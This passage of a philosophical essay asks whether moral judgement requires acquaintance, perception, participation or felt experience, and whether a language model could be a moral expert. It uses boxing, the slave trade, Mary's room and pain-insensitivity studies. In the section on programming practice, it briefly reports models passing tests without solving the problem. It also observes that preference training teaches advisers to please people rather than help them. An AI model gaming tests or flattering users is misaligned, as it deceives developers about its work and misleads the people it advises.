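A more ambitious explanation comes from the tradition of Plato, Kant and W. D. Ross. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes their view as being that people bring moral knowledge to experience, and that anyone with sufficiently developed powers of reason or intuition can have it, whatever their experience has been. Kant therefore anticipated Wollheim's contrast between art and morality, since he required experience for taste but based morality on reason. Other philosophers think that we infer moral knowledge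 partly from experience, as we do scientific knowledge. This does not require acquaintance with the thing judged either, since physicists have learned a great deal about electrons without perceiving one.

Many philosophers also hold that the other facts about an act determine whether it is wrong. If two bouts were exactly alike in their injuries, pay, consent, motives and every other respect, one could not be wrong and the other permissible. But a judge with a full description may still not have everything she needs. The shape of a line determines whether it is graceful, but, as Frank Sibley argued, no description of its shape implies that it is graceful. The exemption for ethics therefore needs a further assumption, that a competent judge can reach the moral verdict from the described facts without perceiving anything. Moral principles would justify that assumption, because they would state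 which facts support which verdicts.

### The case for extending the demand

Suppose that ethics has no such principles, as Kant thought taste has none. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, hold a similar view, that a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another, depending on the rest of the situation. A description would then be a risky basis for a verdict. A reporter who sees a trainer slap his fighter between rounds might write down the slap but leave out that the fighter had asked for it, or that the trainer first checked whether the camera was on him. Without a complete set of principles to determine which details to include, the reporter has to judge for himself what matters, and his readers inherit his mistakes. A spectator at ringside might notice what he missed.

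This shows that descriptions can omit what decides a case, but not that being present is the remedy. The spectator cannot see the fighter's brain scan or his contract, either of which may matter more than the slap. The missing details are also ordinary facts, which the reporter could have stated and a careful reader could have asked about. Kant's point about taste was stronger, since he thought that even a complete list of a building's features would not prove it beautiful. An argument from omission supports asking for fuller accounts and more witnesses. When judging a whole sport, it also supports asking for statistics, because no spectator has followed thirty years' worth of fighters into old age.

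Extending the demand fully to ethics requires showing that an act can have a moral feature that even a complete description would not convey. Lord comes closest to showing this. In his talk *Perceiving the Normative World*, Lord (2022) defended the view that we literally perceive ethical as well as aesthetic features, arguing that this best explains how we learn moral facts about particular cases. *Knowing the Normative World* (Lord 2026) builds a theory of moral and aesthetic knowledge around acquaintance. Lord argues that direct access to a moral fact yields "appreciative knowledge", which enables a person to react to the fact as it deserves. Someone who sees a beaten fighter kept on his feet for the crowd can be appalled by that particular cruelty, while someone who reads that it was cruel may know this without being in a position to appreciate the cruelty in the same way.

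Lord's theory is the most thorough attempt to remove Wollheim's exemption for moral judgments, but it doesn't fully support the argument from acquaintance. Lord allows that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring to others or by inference, and says only that such knowledge always lacks something. By his standard, an ethicist who derives a verdict from a principle also falls short. *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony* (Wodak, 2021) defends approving of things on other people's word, so even the claim that something is lacking is open to dispute. Lord's most relevant claim about expertise is that ethics has a perceptual kind, similar to an art critic's, which philosophers have neglected and should study. A model with access to acts only through text would lack that kind of expertise, though it could still be a weak expert in Mintz-Woo's sense.

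### Understanding in place of acquaintance

Another way to connect the two fields is to say that ethics demands understanding where aesthetics demands acquaintance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that moral judgement requires acquaintance, as philosophers usually interpret the term, but notes that several philosophers do require understanding. Hills has developed the idea for both fields. In one of her examples, the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is a great film. It would be odd for Evelyn to form a confident opinion just by taking his word, because she doesn't grasp why the film is great. The counterpart of that grasp in ethics is moral understanding, which Hills considers vital to moral virtue and to acting well, as Routley (2024) notes in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*.

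At first sight this favours a judge who works from text, because prose conveys reasons well. Anyone can grasp from a medical journal that repeated blows to the head damage the brain, which is a reason against boxing. But nobody can see from an essay how the composition of *Guernica* makes it harrowing without at some point looking at the painting or a reproduction.

Acquaintance may still be necessary for acquiring the concepts a judge needs to grasp a reason. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* argues that people need aesthetic concepts to understand why something is valuable, and that some of these concepts are too fine-grained for certain forms of testimony to teach. Sauchelli argues similarly that someone who has never heard a requiem cannot make much of being told that a piece is one. Some ethical concepts might work in the same way, such as *degrading*, which both describes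 and condemns an act. If nobody can fully grasp what is degrading about a bout without having encountered degradation somewhere, then understanding does require some acquaintance.

But it requires much less than acquaintance with boxing. As in Budd's remark about green, a person needs to have encountered some instances of the property, but not necessarily the one she is judging. Having been mocked by a manager in front of the whole office might be enough. Nearly every adult would pass this test for nearly every practice, so it could not distinguish experts from other people. A text-trained model might fail it for every practice. That depends on whether anyone can acquire a concept such as *degrading* purely from how other people use the word. The examples from painting and music do not settle this, because they concern qualities that people see or hear.

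### Strict, surrogate and evidential versions

An acquaintance requirement for moral judgement can therefore take a strict, a surrogate or an evidential form, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

On the strict version, a judge who is not acquainted with a thing cannot make a sound or authoritative moral judgement of it. That is very hard to believe in general. Nobody alive is acquainted with Roman slavery, yet people who have studied it can judge soundly that it was wrong, and some of them can judge particular Roman institutions with more authority than the rest of us. A defender could limit the strict version to certain features of certain practices, but would then have to say which ones and why.

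The surrogate version requires a judge to have either acquaintance or an adequate surrogate for it. Hanson observes that whether a surrogate is adequate depends on the judgement someone wants to make with it. A film of a bout is good enough for judging whether the referee stopped it too late, but it is a poor guide to what ten years of training did to the fighter's marriage. Text is a better surrogate for some wrongs than for others. Someone who reads a threatening letter has the threat itself in front of her, while someone who reads about a punch has only a description of it. The surrogate version risks becoming trivial. If any account that conveys the relevant facts counts as a surrogate, the version requires only that judges be well informed, which Singer would accept. To require more, it has to specify something besides facts that a surrogate must convey.

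On the evidential version, acquaintance is one strong source of evidence among several. A judge who lacks it usually has less evidence, but other sources can make up some or all of the difference. Acquaintance can also mislead, as when a champion judges the sport that made him rich. If so, premise 1 of the argument from acquaintance is false as it stands, because expert judgement does not require acquaintance. The remaining question is how much a judge who has only read about a practice is likely to miss.

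## What perceiving and taking part add to moral judgement

Someone who reads that a referee stopped a fight too late is relying on what another person noticed. A reporter saw the fighter look at his own trainer without seeming to recognise him, thought this mattered, and wrote it down. Several philosophers hold that noticing what matters, which comes before reasoning about it, is a large part of moral judgement, and that skill in reasoning cannot make up for failing to notice.

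### Noticing before reasoning

In *Moral perception and particularity*, Lawrence Blum argues that moral philosophers have largely ignored how people come to perceive situations as they do, because they have concentrated on principles, choices and obligations. In one of his examples, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train near a woman who is standing with two full shopping bags. Both notice the woman, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John might agree with Joan on every principle about helping strangers, and might argue better than she does, but he has no reason to apply those principles here because he hasn't noticed the woman's discomfort.

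Iris Murdoch told the best-known story of this kind in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A woman thinks her son has married beneath him and sees her daughter-in-law as undignified and tiresomely juvenile. The woman behaves so well that nobody could guess her opinion. But she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, decides to look again, and gradually comes to see the girl as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Panizza reads Murdoch as questioning the distinction between the moral and the non-moral. On this reading, the woman doesn't first register neutral facts about the girl and then add a verdict. Murdoch supposes that the girl has by then emigrated or died, so the woman's judgement improves without any new encounter, through honest attention to what she remembers. She did once know the girl, but in the story good perception depends much more on the perceiver's character than on being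 present.

John McDowell also compares virtue with perception. Vigani (2019) explains in *Virtuous Construal* that, for McDowell, a virtuous person sees situations in a distinctive way, in which some considerations aren't reasons at all. McDowell calls this "silencing". A good trainer who realises that his fighter is concussed doesn't weigh the fighter's health against the prize money, because the money no longer counts as a reason to fight on. On this view, an adviser who lists the money among the reasons for fighting on has misread the situation, even if the advice is to stop. A language model that answers with a balanced list of considerations could make this mistake and still reach the right verdict.

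These views strengthen the argument that readers inherit a reporter's mistakes about what matters. If people pick out the morally relevant features of a situation by perceiving it, someone who judges it from a description relies on the writer's moral perception as well as their honesty. This is a serious problem when the writer is the person asking for advice. A man who tells a chatbot that his wife "made a scene" at dinner may have left out what she was reacting to, and a friend at the table could correct him.

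A description can also mislead without leaving anything out. *Where Should Moral Philosophy Begin?* (2024), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, observes that thought experiments usually make the person who acts more vivid than the people acted upon. Readers of trolley problems imagine themselves at the switch more readily than on the track, and this may bias their verdicts. Being present does not guarantee protection against this bias, since spectators at ringside may be watching the winner rather than the loser.

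The argument's weak point is its assumption that noticing ends once the description is written. A reporter praising a fighter's courage may mention that the fighter asked between rounds which city he was in. A doctor who reads this will recognise a sign of brain injury that the reporter missed. Writers often record details without seeing their importance, and historians rely on such details. A good reader uses something like Joan's sensitivity when reading, and researchers can test whether a model does too. In conversation, a model can also ask what the wife was reacting to.

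### Whether anyone sees wrongness

Joan sees that the woman is uncomfortable, which is a fact about the woman. Some philosophers, including Lord, go further and say that people can see the wrongness of an act. If they are right, a witness has a kind of evidence that no reader has.

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, argues for this view in detail. He grants that seeing a wrong act is not the same as seeing its wrongness, since a dog can see a stabbing without seeing that it is wrong. But suppose a woman watches an aid worker give a small family a bigger box of food than the larger, equally needy families in the line. Audi thinks she can see the injustice by seeing the boxes and the families, much as she sees a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves. She also has a felt sense that the distribution doesn't fit the need, which is part of her experience of the scene and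 not inferred from a premise. Audi accepts that injustice, unlike a colour, has no look of its own. He compares seeing it with seeing that someone is furious, which we do by seeing a red face and hearing screams.

Audi acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a red face is an effect of anger, whereas the unequal boxes are what makes the distribution unjust. He replies that we can perceive something through its grounds as well as through its effects. A review of his book *Moral Perception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a reliable connection between two things isn't enough for us to perceive one through the other. Someone who sees only a ship's wake, for example, doesn't see the ship.

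According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, moral perception would mean that we learn that an act is wrong in much the same way as we learn that there is a cat in the room, so moral knowledge would need no special method. This simplicity is part of the view's appeal, but Crow (2014) doubts that it is real, arguing that some accounts of moral perception tacitly rely on substantive moral knowledge that doesn't come from experience. Audi answers a similar worry by arguing that even a child who watches a stabbing may have grounds for thinking the attacker is doing wrong, without yet having any general belief about stabbings.

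In *Doubts about Moral Perception*, Väyrynen (2017) explains the same experiences differently. In his main example, which comes from Gilbert Harman, someone turns a corner, sees hoodlums set fire to a cat, and doesn't need to work out that this is wrong. Väyrynen compares this witness with a trained physicist who looks at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and immediately "sees" that a proton has gone by. Her visual experience need not represent a proton, because training could have made the step from trail to proton automatic. He thinks that moral beliefs and upbringing likewise prepare people to move at once from what they see to a verdict, and that they feel revulsion at the same moment. Väyrynen's stated target is the claim that wrongness is part of what perceptual experience itself represents, which is stronger than Audi's claim. But if he is right that a habitual inference may be at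 work, Audi's account of the witness faces a serious rival.

Väyrynen points out that people respond to a street child's poverty in the same sort of way when they see it in a photograph, and that they condemn someone who pushes a man off a footbridge even when they only imagine or read about it. He argues that a single ability that works on perception, imagination and description would explain all these responses, whereas an ability to perceive wrongness would explain only some. He also notes that someone who doubts which of two lines is longer can measure them, while someone who doubts whether an act was really wrong usually tries to imagine it from another person's position or looks for a relevant fact she had overlooked. For example, a replay can show when a fighter stopped defending himself, but not whether his consent excused the punches that followed.

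The range of cases favours Väyrynen's explanation, though it doesn't rule out Audi's explanation for people who are present. Premise 1 doesn't follow from either explanation. Audi never claims that moral knowledge comes only from perception, and he thinks that even a witness needs background understanding. To see that a man who slashes tyres is wronging someone, she has to know whose car it is and have some grasp of why destroying another person's property matters. She can also be wrong, for example if she mistakes two friends' staged argument for intimidation.

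A defender of acquaintance is left with a difference of degree and a question about where the ability comes from. Descriptions may trigger the ability less vividly or less reliably than perception does, and Väyrynen suspects that many philosophers have read so many thought experiments about people being pushed off bridges that the descriptions no longer affect them. Both he and his opponents regard the ability as an acquired skill. Wright compares the refined perception of mature moral agents with expert performance, which takes a great deal of practice. People get that practice partly by living among others who hurt, comfort and scold them. A model is trained on other people's descriptions and verdicts, and it is an open question whether these can produce the same skill.

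### Sharing the outlook behind a word

Some of the words people use to judge a practice come from the practice itself. In boxing, saying that a fighter *quit* means roughly that he stopped when he could have gone on, and it expresses contempt for him for stopping. *Quit* is a thick concept, like *brave* and *degrading*, because it both describes and evaluates. A thin concept such as *wrong* does little except evaluate.

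The argument that outsiders cannot master thick concepts comes mainly from McDowell and from Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick" in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out McDowell's version in two premises. If we could separate a thick concept into an evaluation and a neutral description that covered exactly the same cases, someone could learn which cases the concept covers without understanding what its users value. But nobody can do that, so no such separation is possible.

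The second premise is plausible for *quit*. An outsider might begin with the rule that a fighter quits if he gives up before the final bell. She then hears that one man did not quit when his doctor pulled him out with a torn retina, that another did quit when he took a knee after a light punch, and that boxing people disagree about a third who took a knee with a broken eye socket. She can add exceptions to her rule, but she won't know what fighters will say about the next case unless she understands what they admire and what they are ashamed of.

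This doesn't yet show that she has to be a fighter. McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs, and Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that the argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must accept. To show who may judge, the argument needs a further premise, that only insiders can understand the outlook behind the word. Williams did not believe this, since he allowed that a sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, could follow and even anticipate other people's use of a concept without adopting their values. The argument therefore excludes only someone who can't enter into the outlook even in imagination.

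Other philosophers reply to McDowell that the descriptive and evaluative parts are separable. A crude version of this reply says that *rude* means "causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and is bad for that reason". This would allow an outsider to find all the rude acts by using the descriptive half alone, which McDowell denies is possible. In Stephan Burton's subtler version, *selfish* means bad in some way because of a particular instance of putting oneself before others, and the meaning of the word doesn't specify the details that determine which instances qualify. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka build a second evaluation into *courageous*. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm.

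Suppose a boxer fights on with a broken hand because a title is at stake. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, he is courageous only if the title is worth more than the damage to his hand. A promoter and a surgeon could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether he is courageous. An outsider who wants to apply the word as boxers do must therefore know what boxers think a title is worth. So purely descriptive knowledge isn't sufficient on this reply to McDowell. It isn't sufficient on the opposing view either, which holds that thick concepts are irreducibly thick. Roberts (2011) sets out to clarify that view in *Shapelessness and the Thick*.

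A language model, however, has more than descriptive knowledge. McDowell's outsider has to extend the concept to new cases using only non-evaluative similarities, but a model has read what boxing people praise and mock, in their own words. If it can predict how they would use *quit* in new cases, then either it has understood their outlook from text, or using the word as they do doesn't require that understanding. Neither possibility supports the argument from acquaintance. If it can't predict their usage, the reason might be a lack of acquaintance, but it might also be something else, such as too few examples.

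Fluency with an insider's concept also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Many people refuse to call anything *lewd* because they think the word expresses a sexual morality they reject. Similarly, someone could master *quit* and conclude that nobody should shame a man for protecting his eyesight. Williams thought that people often lose a traditional concept when they stand back from their society's practices and ask whether this is the right way to go on. Anyone deciding whether boxing is wrong has to stand back to some extent, and being immersed in the gym may make that harder.

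### Goods that only participants know

Alasdair MacIntyre thought that outsiders are incompetent to judge questions like what a title is worth to a boxer. In *After Virtue* (1981), he describes offering a clever seven-year-old sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, it has every reason to cheat if it can get away with it. But in time the child may come to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose. MacIntyre calls these goods "internal" because people can have them only by taking part in chess or something very like it. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, which people can get in many other ways.

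His other main example is portrait painting. *Missing the point?*, a blog post about cheating at university, explains that the internal goods of portrait painting include excellent portraits and "the good of a certain kind of life", the life of a painter. MacIntyre says we can recognise internal goods only through experience of the practice, and concludes that people who lack that experience are incompetent to judge them. If a fair verdict on a practice has to count everything good in it, such people will leave something out. For example, a panel of doctors can count brain injuries but may not know what the injured men got from the sport.

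MacIntyre weakens this claim when he discusses painting, because he allows that someone might also become competent by systematically learning what portrait painters have to teach. That would cover a critic who has spent years in studios without painting. He doesn't say whether it would cover a critic who had only read what painters wrote, but his concession means that willingness to learn matters as well as practice.

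The argument also assumes too readily that someone who can judge a practice's internal goods can judge the practice itself. *Practice, Reason, and the Good* (Bernacchio and Sinnicks, 2025), which defends MacIntyre's approach to business ethics, concedes that people can't justify commitment to a practice purely from inside it when critics say that other goals matter more. Traditional bankers may find it obvious that banking should preserve its own standards of excellence, but an outsider may reasonably ask whether a more efficient system would do more good. MacIntyre himself came to hold that every society faces the question of what place the goods of each practice should have in its common life. A boxer can say better than anyone what the sport gives him, but his experience doesn't make him an authority on whether that is worth the risk of dementia, especially for other people.

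John Stuart Mill also relies on experienced judges, but he considers people competent to compare two pleasures only if they have experienced both. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all such judges decidedly prefer it, regardless of whether they feel they ought to. Mill says that if a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates about the best way to live, it is because they know only their own side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

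Mill's test excludes people who have never boxed from saying that a quiet life is better than a fighter's. But it may also exclude a man who has been in the gym since he was eight and knows little of any other life. Even the people who pass it are not a fair sample, because those who hated boxing probably left early, and a poll of veterans would miss them. The test is also too narrow to settle whether boxing is moral. If every competent judge agreed that nothing compares with winning a fight, this would show that the pleasure was great, but not that promoters treat fighters justly. And although the judges need to have experienced both pleasures, someone who had experienced neither could still count their votes and report the result.

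### How taking part distorts judgement

Taking part in a practice can also make people worse judges of it. John Newton captained slave ships until 1754, and later wrote that he had never had the least scruple about the trade while he was in it. He did not publish his pamphlet against it until 1788. Thomas Clarkson had never sailed on a slave ship when he entered a Latin essay competition as a Cambridge student in 1785, on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. What he learned, largely from books and papers, horrified him, and he spent much of his life campaigning for abolition. Newton was for many years a far worse judge of the trade than Clarkson, despite his much greater acquaintance with it.

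This is partly because people are slow to condemn what they live on. Habit is another cause, since what shocks a newcomer on the first day may be routine by the hundredth. Members of a practice also learn to excuse it on the grounds that whatever all its respected practitioners do must be acceptable. Mill made a similar point in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) when he asked whether there had ever been a domination that did not seem natural to those who held it.

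Bernacchio and Sinnicks describe a subtler danger, which affects even people who care more about excellence than money. They call it "self-referentiality", Haridimos Tsoukas's term for practitioners' failure to relate their work to the changing needs of people outside. MacIntyre admired the Cummins Engine Company for putting excellent products ahead of profit. But its engineers had learned to want better combustion engines, so Bernacchio and Sinnicks ask how such people could judge fairly whether the world should keep using these engines. Their history of medicine includes a cruder case. When Elizabeth Blackwell applied to Geneva Medical College in New York State, the students, who were asked to vote on her admission, assumed it was a joke. They knew more about medical school than she did, but she became the first woman doctor in the United States and later warned her own students against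 blindly accepting authority.

This sort of error is hard to correct by asking more insiders, because insiders who share an interest tend to make the same mistake. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that the Condorcet theorem requires independent voters. Outsiders who know too little may make mistakes in different directions, some of which will cancel out.

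A defender of acquaintance can accept all of this and reply that it shows only that acquaintance isn't enough for good judgement. Drivers need to see, even though many people with excellent eyesight drive badly. The reply is correct about Newton but harder to apply to Clarkson, who reached a sound verdict without the acquaintance that was supposed to be necessary. He did depend on people who had been on the ships, and he later travelled from port to port to question sailors. His case suggests that somebody has to be acquainted with a practice for anyone to judge it well, but that this person doesn't have to be the judge.

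The people chained below deck knew that the slave trade was wrong long before outsiders such as Clarkson did. They were as closely acquainted with the trade as any captain, but they had no share in the profits and no reason to excuse it. Defenders of acquaintance can therefore say that Newton misjudged the trade because he knew it from a captain's position. This improves their case but makes the requirement harder to meet, because no one occupies every position in a practice. In boxing, the champion, the journeyman who loses for a living and the wife who nurses a retired fighter each know something that the others may not. Someone who has only listened carefully to all three might judge the morality of boxing better than any one of them.

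Bernacchio and Sinnicks reach a related conclusion, that practitioners have reason to hear out even radical outside critics, because those critics may have insights they can learn from. A model has no prize money to lose or career to defend, which may help it as an outside critic, but its knowledge of a practice comes from people who had the time, education and motive to write about it. For example, those who owned or ran slave ships left far more records than the people they carried. Similarly, if most of the people who wrote about boxing admired it, a model could pick up their excuses for it without having had their experience of it.

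### Whether models take part in any practice

Premise 2 allows exceptions, and programming is the most plausible one. MacIntyre defines a practice as a form of human activity, so one could exclude machines by definition. But that wouldn't settle whether a model can learn, by working alongside people, what human participants learn.

*Missing the point?* lists three features of a practice: it makes internal goods possible, it has its own standards of excellence, and it requires people to submit to those standards, often under the guidance of someone more experienced. A model that writes code alongside human programmers is subject to such standards. Developers also train models by giving them programming tasks and adjusting them according to whether their code passes tests, so these models learn from their own attempts as well as from other people's accounts of theirs. But their situation is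 like that of the child who plays chess for sweets, and they have sometimes found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

MacIntyre's examples also suggest that a model could have some of what a participant has without the rest. Chess programs now judge moves better than any grandmaster, and grandmasters defer to them. This makes them authorities on excellence in chess, but it doesn't give them a view on whether the game is worth the childhood a prodigy spends on it. Similarly, a programming model may judge code well but know only from reading what it is like to spend twenty years writing it. *Missing the point?* makes a similar point about students who rely uncritically on generative AI, who can still get their degrees but miss the intellectual formation the work was meant to give them.

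Bernacchio and Sinnicks, following MacIntyre, think that taking part in a good practice gradually teaches people to stand back from their desires, question their reasons and imagine alternatives, and that adults still need colleagues who point out their mistakes. A model may be corrected many times during a task, but it often begins the next one with no memory of those corrections beyond any notes the software has kept. Later training may change the model, but that is very different from how a programmer grows into a job over the years.

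If writing and testing code counts as taking part, the argument from acquaintance doesn't apply to some of a model's judgements about programming. Its opinion that a team should not release unreviewed code could be expert, because it would have first-hand experience of how code fails. But it would only have read about how being woken at night to deal with a fault affects someone's marriage, and its experience of programming wouldn't make its judgements about boxing or nursing expert.

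Giving advice is a less clear case. Advising has standards, since people expect advisers to be honest and tactful and to know their limits, and models now do a great deal of it. But a friend who advises someone to leave a job will probably hear how it turned out, whereas a model usually gets only an immediate reaction. If developers train it on which answers people preferred, it learns what pleases people who ask for advice, which may differ from what helps them. Taking part would also bring an insider's distortions. A model is an insider of a sort on whether people should take moral advice from chatbots, because the company that trained it makes money when they do.

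## Whether a judge must have felt what is being judged

Everyone who argues about boxing has at some time been hurt and frightened, but a language model may never have felt anything. This suggests an argument against treating it as a moral expert that doesn't depend on which practices it has taken part in:

1. How bad suffering is depends on what it is like for the person who suffers.
2. Only someone who has felt suffering knows what it is like.
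3. So a judge who has felt nothing does not know how bad suffering is, and will misjudge harm.

Premise 1 covers only part of the harm in boxing. A fighter's brain can deteriorate for years before he notices anything, and a promoter can cheat him out of his purse without his ever finding out. But a judge who counted only brain damage and money would leave out the headaches, the fear and the later confusion.

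The argument assumes that someone who doesn't know what suffering is like can't know how bad it is, which is doubtful. Health economists estimate how bad an illness is by asking patients how much of their remaining life they would give up to be free of it. If a retired fighter would accept seven healthy years in place of ten with constant headaches, then a year with headaches is worth 0.7 of a healthy year to him. Someone who has never had a headache can read that figure and use it. The fighter may be wrong, since people misremember even their own pain. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman found in 1996 that patients' memories of a painful medical procedure depended mainly on its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. But that is also a problem for judges who have felt pain. A defender of the argument has to explain what the figure leaves out about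 how bad the headaches are.

### What Mary learns

The best-known case of someone who has all the facts and still seems to be missing something is Mary, whom the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees red for the first time. Jackson thought she obviously learns something, and concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. He later gave up that conclusion, but philosophers still disagree about what Mary gains. (What real blind people know about colour is a separate, empirical question.)

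For the moral argument, suppose that Mary has read everything about pain but never felt any, and that she then breaks a rib.

On Jackson's original reading, Mary learns a new fact, that a broken rib feels like *this*. The moral argument needs a reading of this kind, because a missing fact could make her verdict on boxing wrong however well she reasoned. But the missing fact would have to concern how bad the pain is, and she already knew a lot about that, including that a broken rib is worse than a bruise and what people will give up to avoid either. Feeling the pain might help her understand why people rank the two as they do without changing her own ranking. Some philosophers think Mary only comes to know an old fact in a new way, which would give her even less reason to change her verdict.

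David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains abilities instead, such as imagining, remembering and recognising the experience. Someone who lacks these abilities can still have true beliefs about how bad an injury is. But the abilities could matter when nobody has supplied an estimate of the harm. Someone who has broken a rib can try to imagine boxing with a broken rib, while someone who hasn't must reason from the nearest recorded case. This reading predicts that a judge without the experience will do worse in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that such a judge always misjudges harm.

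Earl Conee proposed that Mary gains acquaintance with the experience, rather than knowledge of a fact or an ability. His reading helps the argument from acquaintance least, although it sounds the most favourable to it. If Mary learns no new truth about pain, we can conclude that she had been misjudging harm only if we assume that sound judgement needs acquaintance, which the argument was supposed to prove.

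### Experiences that human judges lack

Human judges are sometimes in Mary's position too. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what certain experiences are like before having them, and that some of these also change what a person cares about. Her examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say they love it, but the change may have altered what they care about. Paul concludes that we cannot make such choices rationally by comparing what each future would be like for us, because we cannot put a value on an experience we cannot imagine. She suggests that we ask instead whether we want to discover who we would become.

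Courts and governments often make decisions about such experiences for other people. A court may have to decide whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, though no judge has grown up both deaf and hearing. Advanced dementia, one of the worst things boxing can lead to, is similar because nobody recovers to describe it. If premise 2 required a judge to have felt the experience at issue, nobody could judge these cases.

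Paul's argument is about choosing one's own future, and some of its difficulties disappear when the choice is about policy. Someone deciding whether to have a child learns little from hearing that most parents are glad they did, since she may be an exception. But a legislator deciding about boxing needs to know what happens to most fighters. She also has a reason not to defer completely to the fighters themselves, because ten years in the ring may have changed what they value, much as becoming a vampire does in Paul's example.

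Still, a human judge trying to imagine dementia can draw on the experience of being lost or confused. A model that has felt nothing cannot do this, and one tradition in moral philosophy suggests that it would lack more than information about particular harms.

### Moral sentimentalism

Moral sentimentalism is the view that morality depends in some basic way on emotions such as approval, guilt and compassion. David Hume wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that someone who examines a wilful murder will find motives, passions and facts, but won't find the vice until he notices his own feeling of disapproval. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), considered a man watching his brother on the rack. The man cannot sense his brother's suffering, so he has to imagine himself in his brother's place, and he can imagine only what he has felt himself. On Smith's account,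 a judge with no sensations could not imagine what the brother suffers.

Sentimentalists might be claiming that people need feelings to have moral concepts at all, or that they need feelings to apply those concepts correctly. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, a man with no sense of humour who has managed a comedy club for thirty years might be able to predict which jokes will get a laugh. He may not fully grasp what *funny* means, but a comedian would be sensible to take his advice. If only the claim about concepts is true, a model that writes "boxing is wrong" may not be making a moral judgement in the full sense, but its statement could still be reliable evidence that boxing is wrong.

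Hume thought a verdict could be correct without a matching feeling. He noticed that we feel more strongly about people close to us than about strangers or historical figures, and that we learn to correct for this. When our feelings don't change, he said, we at least correct our language. For example, a historian can rightly call a Roman emperor as cruel as a living dictator even if only the dictator makes her angry.

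One kind of sentimentalism even allows for a judge with no feelings. On this view, an act is wrong because well-informed, impartial people would disapprove of it, so a judge needs to predict their disapproval but doesn't have to share it. That is harder than predicting what people actually disapprove of. The club manager can't tell when his whole audience has bad taste, and a model trained on English writing from 1750 might have predicted little objection to the slave trade. To do better, it would have had to work out what the same writers would have felt if they had known more and had no stake in the trade.

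### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain resemble the Mary who has never felt pain. They have a rare inherited disorder of the nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared how these patients and people with normal sensation judge the pain of others. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post about the study, the twelve patients showed no discomfort when the researchers pricked them, pressed hard on them or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 °C.

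In one test, participants used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate how painful a described event would be, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the control group's. They were also very similar to the controls at inferring pain from facial expressions. But the patients gave significantly lower and more variable ratings when they watched video clips of accidents in which nobody's face or cries showed how much it hurt, including a boxer badly straining his ankle and a gymnast falling from a bar. They also reacted to the clips with less distress. Patients who scored higher on a test of emotional empathy came closer to recognising the pain.

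The test with described situations most resembles a language model's position, and it counts against the idea that people must have felt pain to know how much things hurt. The patients had presumably heard all their lives that dentistry hurts, so they may have been repeating what other people had told them, but a model would be doing the same. With only twelve patients, the test could also have missed a modest difference. The result for the clips fits Lewis and Nemirow's reading of Mary, because the patients did worse when they saw no outward sign of pain and had to work out from the event alone how much it hurt.

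People who have felt pain can still misjudge it in others. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* cites a comparison of nurses' and heart patients' ratings of the patients' pain. The nurses' ratings were accurate in 60% of cases, too low in 27.6% and too high in 12.4%. Danziger told *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, a French medical newspaper, that we are all more or less insensitive to other people's pain, especially when they show no facial expression or visible injury.

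The patients differ from a judge who has felt nothing, since they know fear, grief and rejection. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, describes a later study in which Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen controls while they watched people being injured. Both groups showed activity in the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with pain. Danziger's team suggested that these regions may respond to the emotional significance of what people see, and the patients may have drawn on their own experience of grief or exclusion. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions that people use to take another person's perspective, but only in the patients. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* adds the possibility that the patients' brains had developed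 differently. So a judge who lacks one kind of feeling may be able to use others in its place, but this leaves open how a judge with no feelings would manage.

### Psychopathy and brain injury

Psychopathy may be a closer case. It is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, little remorse or empathy, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. The Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince* describes a study in which people with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy showed weaker brain responses to others' pain. That is evidence about how they react, but it doesn't show that their moral judgements are mistaken.

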